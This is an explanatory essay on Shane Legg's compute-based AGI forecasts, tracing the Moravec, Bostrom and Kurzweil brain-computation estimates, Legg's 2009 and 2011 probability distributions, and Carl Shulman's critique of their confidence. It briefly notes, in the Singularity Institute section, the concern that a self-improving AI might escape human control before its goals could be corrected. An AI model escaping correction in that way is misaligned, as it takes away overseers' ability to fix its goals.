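# Shane Legg's compute-based AGI forecasts and the insight-driven view at the early Singularity Institute

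## Shane Legg, the Singularity Institute, and earlier forecasts from computing power

Shane Legg is a machine-learning researcher from New Zealand who in 2010 co-founded DeepMind, the London company that is now part of Google. Around that time he thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, would probably arrive in the late 2020s, and that it was the greatest risk of the century. Few of his colleagues shared either view. His forecast relied on the growth of compute, the amount of calculation available to run or train an AI system. The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit in California, was one of the few organisations that took the risk as seriously as he did. But many people around it expected AGI to come from a new insight into intelligence, which a small team might have in any year and whose timing could not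 be predicted from hardware trends.

Legg based his dates on a method that others had used since the 1970s. A few writers, above all the roboticist Hans Moravec and later the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had estimated how much computing the brain does and then used the trend in hardware to predict when a machine would match it.

### Legg's training and AIXI

Legg studied mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American companies that specialised in AI, according to the speaker's biography for a talk he gave in London (Wood, 2009, *Machine super intelligence*). One of these companies was Webmind, a startup run by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*. Around 2000 he read Kurzweil. In 2003 he returned to university for a doctorate under Marcus Hutter in Lugano, Switzerland, and he defended his thesis in June 2008. He then became a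 postdoctoral researcher at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, which studies the mathematics of how brains learn. In London he met Demis Hassabis, with whom he and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind. Hassabis started the company with a twenty-year plan to reach AGI (Pillay, 2024, *Demis Hassabis*). Legg was chief scientist from the founding and became chief AGI scientist when Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory in 2023, according to TIME.

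Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), was about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Hutter took the setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Chess fits this scheme, as do Legg's examples of landing an aeroplane and writing an award-winning novel.

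Suppose first that the agent knows exactly how its environment will respond. Then choosing well takes only brute force. The agent runs through every possible future, weights each by its probability, adds up the rewards (counting distant ones for less, so that the sum stays finite) and takes the action with the highest expected total. A real agent does not know its environment, and here Hutter adapted an idea that Ray Solomonoff had developed in the 1960s for predicting sequences. The agent entertains every environment that a computer program could describe, all at once, and gives each a starting weight of

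$$2^{-K}$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a ten-bit description starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs twenty bits starts with about one in a million. Simple worlds therefore count for much more than complicated ones. As observations come in, the environments that predicted them well gain influence over those that predicted them badly, and the agent plans against the weighted mixture.

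Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He also proved that in any class of environments where some general agent can eventually learn to perform optimally, AIXI's performance converges to the optimum. This second result doesn't apply when an agent can't recover from an early mistake. Legg gives the example of an environment with two unmarked doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to permanent nothing. AIXI can only guess, because it can't learn which door is right until it has gone through one. Legg also notes that no general bound guarantees fast learning. If only one of $N$ buttons gives the reward, any agent without prior information has to try them one by one.

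No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment and the search through futures has no end. Legg says in the thesis abstract that the theory assumes infinite computational resources. Someone who spent years on it would naturally start thinking about AI from unlimited compute, where the theory already defines what a superintelligent machine would do. The remaining question is how much of that performance a finite machine can get, and it is a fairly short step from there to treating compute as the scarce ingredient. This is an interpretation of Legg's background, and he does not argue it in the thesis. If anything, he is cautious there, calling the practical methods that people had derived from the theory a "mere shadow" of it. In his chapter on computable agents, he also proves some discouraging limits on how general a simple prediction program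 can be.

He also conceded that nobody could predict when a theoretical breakthrough would come. With the right insight, he wrote, any one of a dozen existing techniques might suddenly advance, and one of his examples was the artificial neural network. This is a program made of many simple units, joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers. Researchers usually train it by gradient descent: they measure the error in the output, calculate which way to change each connection to reduce that error, adjust all the connections slightly, and repeat the process a great many times. Networks with many layers were hard to train this way in the 2000s. One remedy was the deep belief network, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2006 and which researchers typically trained one layer at a time before fine-tuning the whole. The systems Legg and his contemporaries had in mind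 when they discussed progress in machine learning were of this kind, and were tiny by present standards.

### The Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began in 2000 around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, and took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. It worried mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that can improve its own design becomes better at making further improvements and might escape human control before anyone could correct its goals. Yudkowsky therefore wanted developers to design AI from the start to keep goals that are good for people, ideally with proof that it would. He called this Friendly AI.

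Legg had several links with the Institute. When he finished his doctorate, he won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, which he listed in the biography that Wood printed. In the closing pages of his thesis, he called the Institute "perhaps the premier organisation" working on the safe and beneficial development of powerful AI. He saw the speakers at its 2007 conference, who included Peter Norvig of Google and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, as a sign that people were starting to take the subject seriously. But he added that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The Institute, in turn, included a work of Hutter's among its core readings, and Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with it, was investigating whether AIXI theory could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines.

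The people who disagreed about dates knew each other's work and mostly shared a worry about superintelligent machines. Legg took some risk by praising the Institute in his 2008 doctoral thesis, since by his account the topic was "almost taboo" among researchers.

### From the retina to a year

A forecast from computing power needs a measure of speed, and the usual one is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP without the S is a total. A machine that runs at $10^{13}$ FLOPS for a day performs about $10^{18}$ FLOP. The early forecasters compared speeds: they asked how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does, moment by moment. (They often wrote of "operations" or "instructions" per second instead of FLOPS. The units are not quite the same, but the difference is small beside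 the other uncertainties.)

The whole method fits in one line. If the brain needs $N$ operations per second, and a machine in year $T_0$ performs $C_0$, and speed for a given price doubles every $d$ years, then machines reach the brain's speed in the year

$$T = T_0 + d \cdot \log_2\!\left(\frac{N}{C_0}\right).$$

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the computing power required, which makes the method look less sensitive to errors than one might expect. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is ten times too low makes the forecast only five years too early.

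Moravec came to this out of frustration with slow hardware. In the early 1970s he was trying to make a computer see in stereo, and his mainframe could not do even that in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field was waiting on theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec (2004) tells this story in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The disagreement over whether AI was held back by hardware or by a lack of insight is evidently much older than the Singularity Institute.

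His first estimate, based on comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, was about $10^{12}$ operations per second, a million times the speed of the machines AI researchers then used. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he argued that electronics could close that gap in ten years and that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". He had in mind an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, but no such effort took place.

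In his book *Mind Children* (1988) he redid the sum more carefully, beginning with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because biologists understood it unusually well and because robot-vision programs did a comparable job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, calls the comparison a "rough conversion factor" between nerve tissue and computing. It goes like this:

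1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina refreshes this picture about ten times a second, so it makes some ten million detections per second.
2. A robot-vision program needs on the order of a hundred computer operations for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about $10^9$ operations per second, which was the speed of a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the day.
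3. The brain is much larger than the retina. Moravec scaled up by a factor of ten thousand and got $10^{13}$ operations per second, or ten thousand Crays, as he put it in *The Universal Robot*, an essay of 1991.
4. Computing had been getting cheaper by roughly a hundredfold per decade, which is a doubling every eighteen months. The Cray 2 came out in 1985. A ten-thousandfold increase at that rate takes twenty years, so a supercomputer should reach $10^{13}$ around 2005. For the same power to fall in price from $10 million to $1,000 is another factor of ten thousand and another twenty years.

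The last step is a reconstruction with round numbers, but its result is close to the dates in the book. Moravec wrote that if the trend held, a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030.

Step 3 is the weak one. In his 2004 account, Moravec says that he scaled by the number of neurons. The usual round figures are a hundred million neurons in the retina and a hundred billion in the brain, which give a factor of one thousand, so the 1988 figure seems to contain some further allowance. In 1998 he switched to volume, arguing that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the factor to a hundred thousand and the estimate to $10^{14}$, or in Moravec's units 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). His date for the personal computer hardly moved, because computing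 costs had begun to fall faster. All of these figures also assume that a given amount of tissue does as much useful computation in the rest of the brain as in the retina. Nobody had shown that, and the retina's job is simple compared with, say, planning a journey.

### Did Moravec predict AGI for 2010?

Moravec's forecasting record matters for judging Legg's because the two used much the same method, but people disagree about what Moravec's record is. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with an invented conversation set in 1988, in which Moravec predicts strong AI, an older name for roughly what people now call AGI, for "2010 or thereabouts". This fictional Moravec reasons that a brain runs at $10^{13}$ operations per second and that supercomputers will reach that speed by about 2010, so strong AI should arrive then. Yudkowsky uses the conversation to argue against all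 forecasts of this type, which is a broader question than what Moravec wrote.

Critics of the essay replied that Moravec had not promised this. They pointed to a section of *Mind Children* headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028 when counted from the book's publication in 1988. Moravec's statement about a supercomputer before 2010 is conditional on the trend continuing, and it concerns what hardware will be on sale, not whether anyone will have a mind to run on it.

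The critics have the stronger case, mainly because Moravec's thinking had changed, and the 2010 reading fits his views in the 1970s better than it fits *Mind Children*. In the 1970s he did tie human-level AI to the largest machine that a determined government could build. By the mid-1980s, he recalls in the 2004 account, even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely. Robotics researchers had been stuck for decades with machines of about a million operations per second, and he now cared about when they could afford the required power. He noted in 2004 that several supercomputers had already passed $10^{13}$, "though not available for robotics work", and he did not treat this as a failed forecast.

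It is less clear that Moravec meant 2028 as a firm date for AGI. The heading may refer to human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer, and at least one reader who went back to the book read it that way. Elsewhere in the book, Moravec describes robots that will work alongside people in half a century, with far better reasoning than ours and similar perception and movement, which points to the late 2030s. He probably expected affordable hardware by about 2030 and humanlike machines around then or within the following decade.

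Yudkowsky does credit Moravec with the hardware half of the forecast, and says that supercomputers reached $10^{13}$ operations per second in 2008, but they reached that speed earlier. Moravec describes a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million and had benchmarked above that speed by April 2004. According to Legg, the fastest machine in the world in 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, ran at $10^{15}$, a hundred times faster. The supercomputer Moravec predicted thus arrived well before 2010 and cost less than he had forecast.

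On the more plausible reading of Moravec's forecast, the method Legg adopted had produced one prediction that could be checked by 2009, about hardware, and it was correct. The prediction about intelligence could not be tested for about another twenty years. If Moravec had instead predicted AGI for 2010, Legg would have been adopting a method that was about to fail publicly.

### Bostrom, Kurzweil and the figure Legg used

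In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a range for the brain's computing power. His upper estimate, roughly $10^{17}$ operations per second, counted every signal at every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. It assumed $10^{11}$ neurons, about 5,000 synapses per neuron, a hundred signals per second at each synapse and a few bits per signal. His lower estimate was Moravec's $10^{14}$, which allows only a thousand operations per second for each neuron and so assumes that an efficient program can replace whole groups of neurons without simulating each one. Bostrom cautioned that engineers might learn how to make such shortcuts only by studying a working simulation of the whole brain, which would be too late to help the first builders. If Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) held, hardware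 would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He thought superhuman AI was likely within the first third of the 21st century.

Kurzweil made a similar calculation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied a hundred billion neurons by a thousand connections each and two hundred calculations per second per connection to get $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, and he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed around 2020. He expected a machine to be able to pass for human in conversation in 2029, which left about nine years to work out the software, largely by studying the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he kept the 2029 date, used $10^{16}$ as his working figure for the brain, and predicted that the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, would come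 in 2045.

Legg's thesis contains the same calculation in a few lines. A human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has on the order of $10^{14}$ synapses, and neurons can fire about a hundred times per second, so the brain performs something like $10^{16}$ operations per second. Legg calls this estimate crude and cites Moravec and Kurzweil for it. Kurzweil's number matches, but Moravec's was a hundred times lower by then, because he based his on the computing power an efficient program would need to do the retina's work, whereas Kurzweil and Legg counted connections and assumed that every possible signal requires one operation.

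Legg wrote that if $10^{16}$ FLOPS was a hundred times too low, the world would have to wait ten more years for a fast enough computer, which implies a doubling time of eighteen months. At that rate, the full spread of estimates from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ moves the date by twenty years. He did not claim to know which estimate was right, and reported that molecular neuroscientists tended to think the brain needed much more than $10^{16}$, while some theoretical neuroscientists thought it could be less. Machines of $10^{16}$ FLOPS were already being designed in 2008, and a group at IBM had announced a simulation with 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses, about the scale of a mouse's cortex, running at one-seventh of real speed. Legg took such projects as evidence that the gap between supercomputers and brains was smaller than many people supposed.

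The thesis gives no date for AGI. Its last chapter argues only that nobody could completely rule out intelligent machines in the foreseeable future, and that this was reason enough to prepare. Legg was less reserved on his blog. In a December 2009 post, quoted in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Fernhout, 2009), he wrote that for the previous ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025.

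## How Legg derived a date in the late 2020s

Legg reviewed his predictions on his blog once a year. In the review of 7 December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he explained why he expected AGI around 2025. He started with hardware, then discussed algorithms and the brain, and ended with his dates. He gave no formula connecting these parts, so readers have to infer how much each contributed.

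### The graph of the fastest computers

Legg had drawn his hardware graph for a talk at the Gatsby Unit. It plots the speeds, in FLOPS, that the fastest computers of the previous fifty years reached on LINPACK, a standard test in which a machine solves a large system of linear equations.

Legg extended the line beyond 2010 with three machines. Two were already partly built, and he noted that estimates made so close to delivery had usually been about right. The third, a machine of $10^{18}$ FLOPS (one exaFLOPS) in 2019, was more speculative. IBM was discussing how to build it from the technology of a 20-petaFLOPS ($2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPS) machine due in a little over a year. Legg marked the 2019 point in grey because it was nine years away, but from what he had read on supercomputing sites, he thought the view that the target was achievable was fairly mainstream.

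From the graph he predicted that the fastest computer would run at about $10^{18}$ FLOPS by 2020 and at $10^{20}$ before 2030. IBM's Roadrunner had reached $10^{15}$ in 2008, so the 2020 figure implies a thousandfold increase in twelve years, or a doubling about every fourteen months. The increase from 2020 to 2030 is only a hundredfold, or a doubling about every eighteen months. This fits his remark that the later figure held even if growth slowed a bit after 2020. Kurzweil had claimed that the growth was "double exponential", meaning the doubling time was getting shorter. Legg had been sceptical of this. After compiling the data he thought there was some evidence for it, but he doubted that it would last much longer.

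Legg trusted the trend mainly because it had already continued past predictions that it would end. People told him in 1990 that supercomputers couldn't keep up this growth for another decade, and others told him the same in 2000. A trend's past continuation is not very strong evidence by itself, but Legg was extending this one by only ten or twenty years, and the machines for the first of those years were already under construction. When a commenter asked about a paper that put the physical limits of computing 75 years away, he replied that this was too distant to affect his forecast.

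In his thesis, Legg had estimated that the brain performs roughly $10^{16}$ operations per second. By that estimate, the 20-petaFLOPS machine would outpace a human brain in about 2011. The exaFLOPS machine would be as fast as a hundred brains, and the machine of the late 2020s would be as fast as ten thousand, which Legg called "just plain nuts".

All of this depends on $10^{16}$ being roughly right, and it could be far too low. Some scientists had recently claimed evidence that the brain exploits quantum effects, in which case counting signals between neurons would miss most of its computing. Legg asked a quantum physicist at University College London, who had read the papers and thought they relied on assumptions that nearly everyone in the field considered false. A commenter then suggested that the brain might solve some problems by letting protein molecules settle into low-energy shapes,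 which a computer would need a few more orders of magnitude of computing power to imitate. Legg answered that quantum states don't survive in a warm liquid, but molecules can settle into shape without any quantum computing. He could have used his own graph to give a better reply, since the fastest machines would still reach the required speed around 2025 if the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought.

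### What was left for computing power to do

Legg concluded that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" in whether AGI was possible, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He wrote that more computer power would still help, because it gives researchers a stronger tool for searching for algorithms and allows the ones they find to be less efficient.

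As computers get faster, researchers can use less efficient algorithms. Suppose someone finds an algorithm that does what the brain does but needs a hundred times as many operations. If the brain runs at $10^{16}$ operations per second, this algorithm needs $10^{18}$, and on Legg's trend the largest machine can run it in about 2020. An algorithm ten thousand times less efficient than the brain becomes usable shortly before 2030. The date still depends on someone finding a workable algorithm, but it doesn't have to be as efficient in 2028 as it would have had to be in 2011.

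Machine learning already offered an example of the point about search. Legg had read a paper in which graphics cards, chips made for drawing video games, trained large deep belief networks about a hundred times faster than an ordinary processor. Training such a network is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers, and a graphics card does many multiplications at once. If computing speed doubles every eighteen months, a hundredfold gain equals about ten years of ordinary progress. A researcher who had waited three months for a result could now get it in a day and try something else. Legg added that a PC with two high-end cards already ran at around $10^{13}$ FLOPS on this kind of arithmetic.

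One reader doubted that this was the right kind of hardware, since the brain runs on about 30 watts. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency. Cutting the frequency by a factor of ten reduces each core's energy use to a hundredth, so a hundred cores can run on the same supply. Each core is ten times slower, but together they do ten times as much work, provided the problem splits into many small parts. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times per second, while a processor's clock ticks billions of times, and Legg thought this explained much of the brain's low energy use. He considered graphics cards a step closer to the brain, but still many orders of magnitude away from it.

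### Reinforcement learning in the brain

The longest part of the post is about algorithms. Legg had spent the year among neuroscientists and had come to think that what they were finding in the brain resembled "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". He described a brain that builds layers of increasingly abstract patterns for perception and action, uses a separate system for precisely timed movement, and does reinforcement learning underneath these.

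The form of reinforcement learning he had in mind is temporal difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward it can expect from situation $s$ onwards. When it moves from $s$ to a new situation $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, it calculates

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that makes distant rewards count for less. If $\delta$ is positive, things have turned out better than the learner expected, and it raises $V(s)$ a little; if $\delta$ is negative, it lowers it. Consider an animal that hears a tone shortly before it gets food. At first the food is the surprise. After many repetitions the food is fully expected, and the surprise comes with the tone instead. Neuroscientists had found that cells releasing the chemical dopamine behave in much this way, and Peter Dayan, Legg's supervisor at the Gatsby Unit, was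 one of the people who had connected the two.

Some details remained open. The evidence pointed to three versions of the method at once:

- In actor-critic learning, one component chooses actions and another scores them.
- In Q-learning, the learner estimates the value of each action on the assumption that it will act as well as possible afterwards.
- In Sarsa, it assumes that it will carry on behaving as it does now.

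Legg expected researchers to sort this out within a year or so. He also listed features of the brain's system that a designer would want in a sophisticated learner, such as internal rewards for useful information and the ability to switch between planning with a model of the world and relying on learned habits. When he asked leading experts whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the brain within ten years, they told him they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked. A few months later he made the same case in a seminar at Oxford. In the abstract, printed in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, he acknowledged that much about the brain was still a mystery but argued that the emerging picture gave "useful design insights" for AGI.

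Many people had told Legg over the years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He answered in the comments that the brain's use of it was a good hint that a working design could include it. He wrote that as such hints accumulate, the space in which a working design is known to exist "contracts exponentially". For example, if each hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten hints leave about one in a thousand.

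This gives a reason to expect progress, but it doesn't give a date. Nobody knew how large the space of designs was to begin with, or how many hints it would take to find one that works. The commenter Legg was replying to had read a fair number of neuroscience papers the previous year and seen nothing distinctly relevant to AGI in them. He complained that there never seemed to be a timeline for when things would become clearer. Legg's experts had given him a timeline only for the component they already understood best.

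### A substitute for the cortex

Legg called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack". He expected neuroscientists to have much more detailed maps of its wiring soon, but he did not find wiring very enlightening on its own. Watching the cortex at work would be more useful, but the methods for doing that were limited. Even with better methods, researchers would still have to work out what the cortex does from their observations. He suspected that for at least five years, and probably longer, neuroscience of the cortex would not be much use to people building AGI.

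He therefore expected machine learning to supply this part. He guessed that within the next ten years researchers would develop "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models" to fill the role of the cortex in an AGI. A generative model learns the structure of its data well enough to produce new examples. The models he meant would learn this structure in layers, from simple features to abstract ones, and would handle data that unfold over time, such as speech or video.

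Deep belief networks were his leading candidates. He also named liquid computation and slow feature analysis, which searches a fast-changing input for things that change slowly, such as the presence of a dog in a film whose pixels change constantly. In the comments he recommended a close relative of liquid computation, echo state computation, in which the researcher feeds the input into a large random network and trains only the final layer, which reads out an answer. Legg liked it because a system with a very simple design could compute many things at once in a tangled way, and he thought some of the brain's processing might be similar.

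This guess about the cortex is the weakest part of his forecast, and he gave no calculation for the ten-year figure. He was fairly open about the weakness, saying he hoped to spend most of the following year studying the subject so that he would have a clearer picture by his next review. When a reader elsewhere in the comments offered a list of steps towards AGI, Legg replied that "serious mountains" remained in the technical details of how some key parts would work. His knowledge of machine learning makes his guess worth more than a layman's, but the quality of his technical bets is a separate question from how he dated them.

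### How far the forecast was "compute-based"

If Legg had applied the simplest version of Moravec's method, he would have predicted AGI for about 2011, when the largest computer was expected to pass $10^{16}$ FLOPS. He chose a date fourteen years later, and most of that delay must be time he allowed for developing the algorithms.

Legg described the sequence he imagined in a talk in London on Halloween 2009. According to Wood's *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (2009), the last slide listed three things that Legg assumed would be in place by the early 2020s. Desktop computers of $10^{15}$ FLOPS would be widely available, researchers would have powerful algorithms related to deep belief networks, and neuroscientists would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would then be working on brain-like designs. Some would get promising results and gain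 access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops. On this account, groups with cheap hardware and roughly the right parts produce AGI a few years after the parts become available. With the parts due by about 2020, a most likely date of 2025 is reasonable.

The talk also demonstrated that general learning algorithms could work on real computers, using MC-AIXI, a cut-down version of Hutter's ideal agent. MC-AIXI considers only a restricted family of models and samples possible futures at random instead of examining them all. It had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, mazes in which it could see only its immediate surroundings, and simple computer games such as Pac-Man, all without built-in strategies. Wood reports that its developers were teaching it draughts next and planned to go on to chess. These achievements are small, but such a program generally plays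 better when it can sample more futures, so faster computers would directly improve its play.

Legg could also have made a calculation based on PC hardware, but did not. If a PC with good graphics cards ran at $10^{13}$ FLOPS in 2009, and speed doubled every eighteen months, a PC would reach $10^{15}$ in 2019 and $10^{16}$ in 2024. A single researcher would then have the computing power of a brain on the desk about a year before Legg's favourite date of 2025. This is close to the affordable hardware that Moravec had come to care about. The closeness of the two dates may well be a coincidence, since Legg had settled on 2025 long before those graphics cards existed.

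Legg gave a different explanation in October 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* how he had arrived at his estimate so early. Legg said that he had formed the belief around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from it the idea that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. This growth would make algorithms that could use both more valuable, so people would have a growing incentive to look for them. Better algorithms would in turn make computing power and data more valuable, which would draw in more investment. He had also worked out that, if people found such algorithms, it should become possible during the 2020s to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He thought that would be when "big things would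 start to happen".

Compute plays a larger role in this version than in the post, because the growth of hardware is itself the reason to expect the algorithms. This is quite a good economic argument, and it explains why someone might expect discoveries at roughly the right time without knowing what they would be. But Legg gave this account fourteen years after the post, when language models trained on enormous amounts of text had made the importance of data obvious, and the 2009 post contains nothing about the growth of data. The two accounts are compatible, but the post is better evidence of what he thought in 2009, because people tend to remember their reasons as neater than they were.

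Legg wrote in 2009 that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years, and in 2010 he dated the prediction to 1999. Whether it dates from 1999 or 2001, he made it before he had studied neuroscience and before anyone had trained a deep belief network, so these can't have been his original reasons for choosing 2025. At most, they persuaded him to keep the date. The forecast may have stayed the same through ten years of new evidence because it was right from the start or because Legg had become attached to it, and his description of the evidence doesn't show which.

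"Compute-based" is therefore a fair description of where the date came from, and of Legg's confidence that nothing physical stood in the way, but it is misleading if it suggests that he read 2025 off a graph. The essayist Tim Tyler commented under the post that his own estimate from October 2008 agreed with Legg's "to the year". In *How long before superintelligence?*, Tyler treats hardware as giving only the earliest possible date and software as the real obstacle. He tries to measure how hard the software is, but gets no useful answer from the information in the human genome, the time that evolution took, or the effort of copying the brain. He has more hope for tracking machines' scores on tests such as the board game Go, although Go programmers' forecasts were spread over centuries. His curve still peaks around 2025, but neither he nor Legg derived that year, which makes their agreement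 less impressive.

### The numbers behind "2028"

In the 2009 post Legg replaced his single date with a probability distribution. Its mode, the most likely year, was still about 2025, but its mean was 2028. He said that he had not become more pessimistic, but that writing his beliefs down systematically had made him notice how much probability he assigned to the years between 2030 and 2040, which raised the mean. His 90% region ran from 2018 to 2036. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

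He repeated the forecast on 31 December 2011, in a post that Patel read back to him in their interview. This time he called the distribution log-normal and kept the mode at 2025 and the mean at 2028, assuming no nuclear war or similar disaster. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, would have learned nearly all of these abilities, and could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

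A waiting time is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The wait can't be negative, and the distribution has a long tail on the late side, which makes it a natural choice for a forecast of this kind. It has two parameters, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and

$$\text{mode} = e^{\mu - \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{median} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}.$$

Legg gave the mode and the mean, and these are enough to recover everything else once the clock has a starting point. He did not state one. The start of 2012, the day after he published the post, is an assumption, but an obvious one. The mode is then 13 years away and the mean 16. Dividing the mean by the mode removes $\mu$ and leaves

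$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\!\left(\tfrac{16}{13}\right) \approx 0.138, \qquad \sigma \approx 0.37.$$

The median is 14.9 years, which falls almost exactly at the beginning of 2027. There is a 10% chance of AGI by about 2021 and a 90% chance by about 2036. If the calculation starts in 1999, when Legg first made the prediction, the median is still 2027, but the 10% and 90% points move to about 2019 and 2038.

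The 2009 figures also fit a log-normal. One that starts at the beginning of 2010 and has that mode and mean puts close to 90% of its probability between 2018 and 2036, as Legg said. Only about 2% falls before 2018 and roughly 10% after 2036, so he seems to have given the most probable stretch of years rather than a range with 5% at each end. He was therefore about 90% sure, not 95%, that AGI would arrive by 2036.

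Legg had given a rather different answer earlier in 2011, in an interview about the risks of AI. The interviewer asked him by what years he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. He answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

| Forecast | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post of December 2009 (log-normal counted from 2010) | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |
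| Interview, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Post of 31 December 2011 (log-normal counted from 2012) | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |

Legg's interview answers imply a much wider distribution than his log-normal from the end of 2011. That log-normal gives about a 1% chance of AGI by 2018 and a less than 1% chance that it comes after 2050. In the interview he put both at 10%. His three interview answers also fit a log-normal quite well, but with a $\sigma$ of about 0.72, nearly twice that of the 2011 distribution. Its mode would be around 2021 or 2022 and its mean around 2033. He never gave that mode or mean as his forecast.

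Both forecasts assume that there is no catastrophe, so their conditions can't explain the difference. Perhaps Legg answered the interviewer in round numbers without checking them against his curve, or perhaps a direct question about a 90% chance made him think harder about how AGI might be delayed. The two forecasts, made in the same year, have similar midpoints but different widths. Going by the log-normal, Legg would have been very surprised by a world without AGI in 2040, but going by his interview answers, he would have been only moderately surprised.

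Later accounts also often fail to distinguish a mean of 2028 from a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. If a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2020, 2025 or 2045, the mean is 2030, but there is a two-in-three chance that it arrives before then. The late tail of Legg's log-normal distribution has a similar but smaller effect, giving AGI about a 57% chance of arriving before the start of 2028. The median is only about a year earlier than the mean, which is a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the whole forecast, but it matters for scoring what he said. Legg gave even odds by 2028 in the 2011 interview and repeated the claim to Patel in 2023.

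Legg has also become more specific about what would count as AGI. In 2011 he called "human level" a vague term, because a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. He suggested that one sign of AGI getting close would be a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and transfer what it understood from one game to another. He later told Patel that AGI is a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people can typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports a more recent distinction. His even odds by 2028 apply to a "minimal AGI" that can do what most people can do, and he expects a "full AGI" that covers exceptional human achievements three to six years later.

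### Shulman's objection to the 90% region

Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the Singularity Institute, objected to the confidence of the 2009 forecast in the comments under Legg's post, without arguing for another date. He asked whether other people as clever as Legg, who knew as much about AI and neuroscience, would also put their predictions in such a narrow range. It seemed that they would not, so Shulman wrote that Legg could be 90% confident in 2018 to 2036 only if he had a good explanation for why the others had reached different conclusions.

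Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI, and also thought about the exponential growth of computing. The few he had asked gave roughly the same estimates as his, though he admitted there was "quite likely a selection bias here", both in whom he asked and in who studied all of these subjects. Shulman then offered Josh Tenenbaum of MIT as a counterexample. Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of how people learn and reason, had strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, and he disagreed very strongly with Legg's estimates, especially the 90%.

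"Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He added that Tenenbaum approached the subject from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help much with AGI. When Shulman asked how much of it he had read, Legg said not a lot. People had sent him a few example papers some years earlier, and he had found them shaky and speculative, closer to philosophy than to science. He thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

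Shulman had the better of this exchange. Legg may have been right that machine learning would be more productive than cognitive science, but that is a view about which research will succeed, and he had formed it on a small sample. To keep his 90% he needed to be nearly certain of it. Suppose he was 80% sure that his way of looking at the problem was correct, and suppose that on a view like Tenenbaum's AGI had a 20% chance of arriving between 2018 and 2036. (Both numbers are invented for the example.) His overall probability for those years should then have been

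$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76.$$

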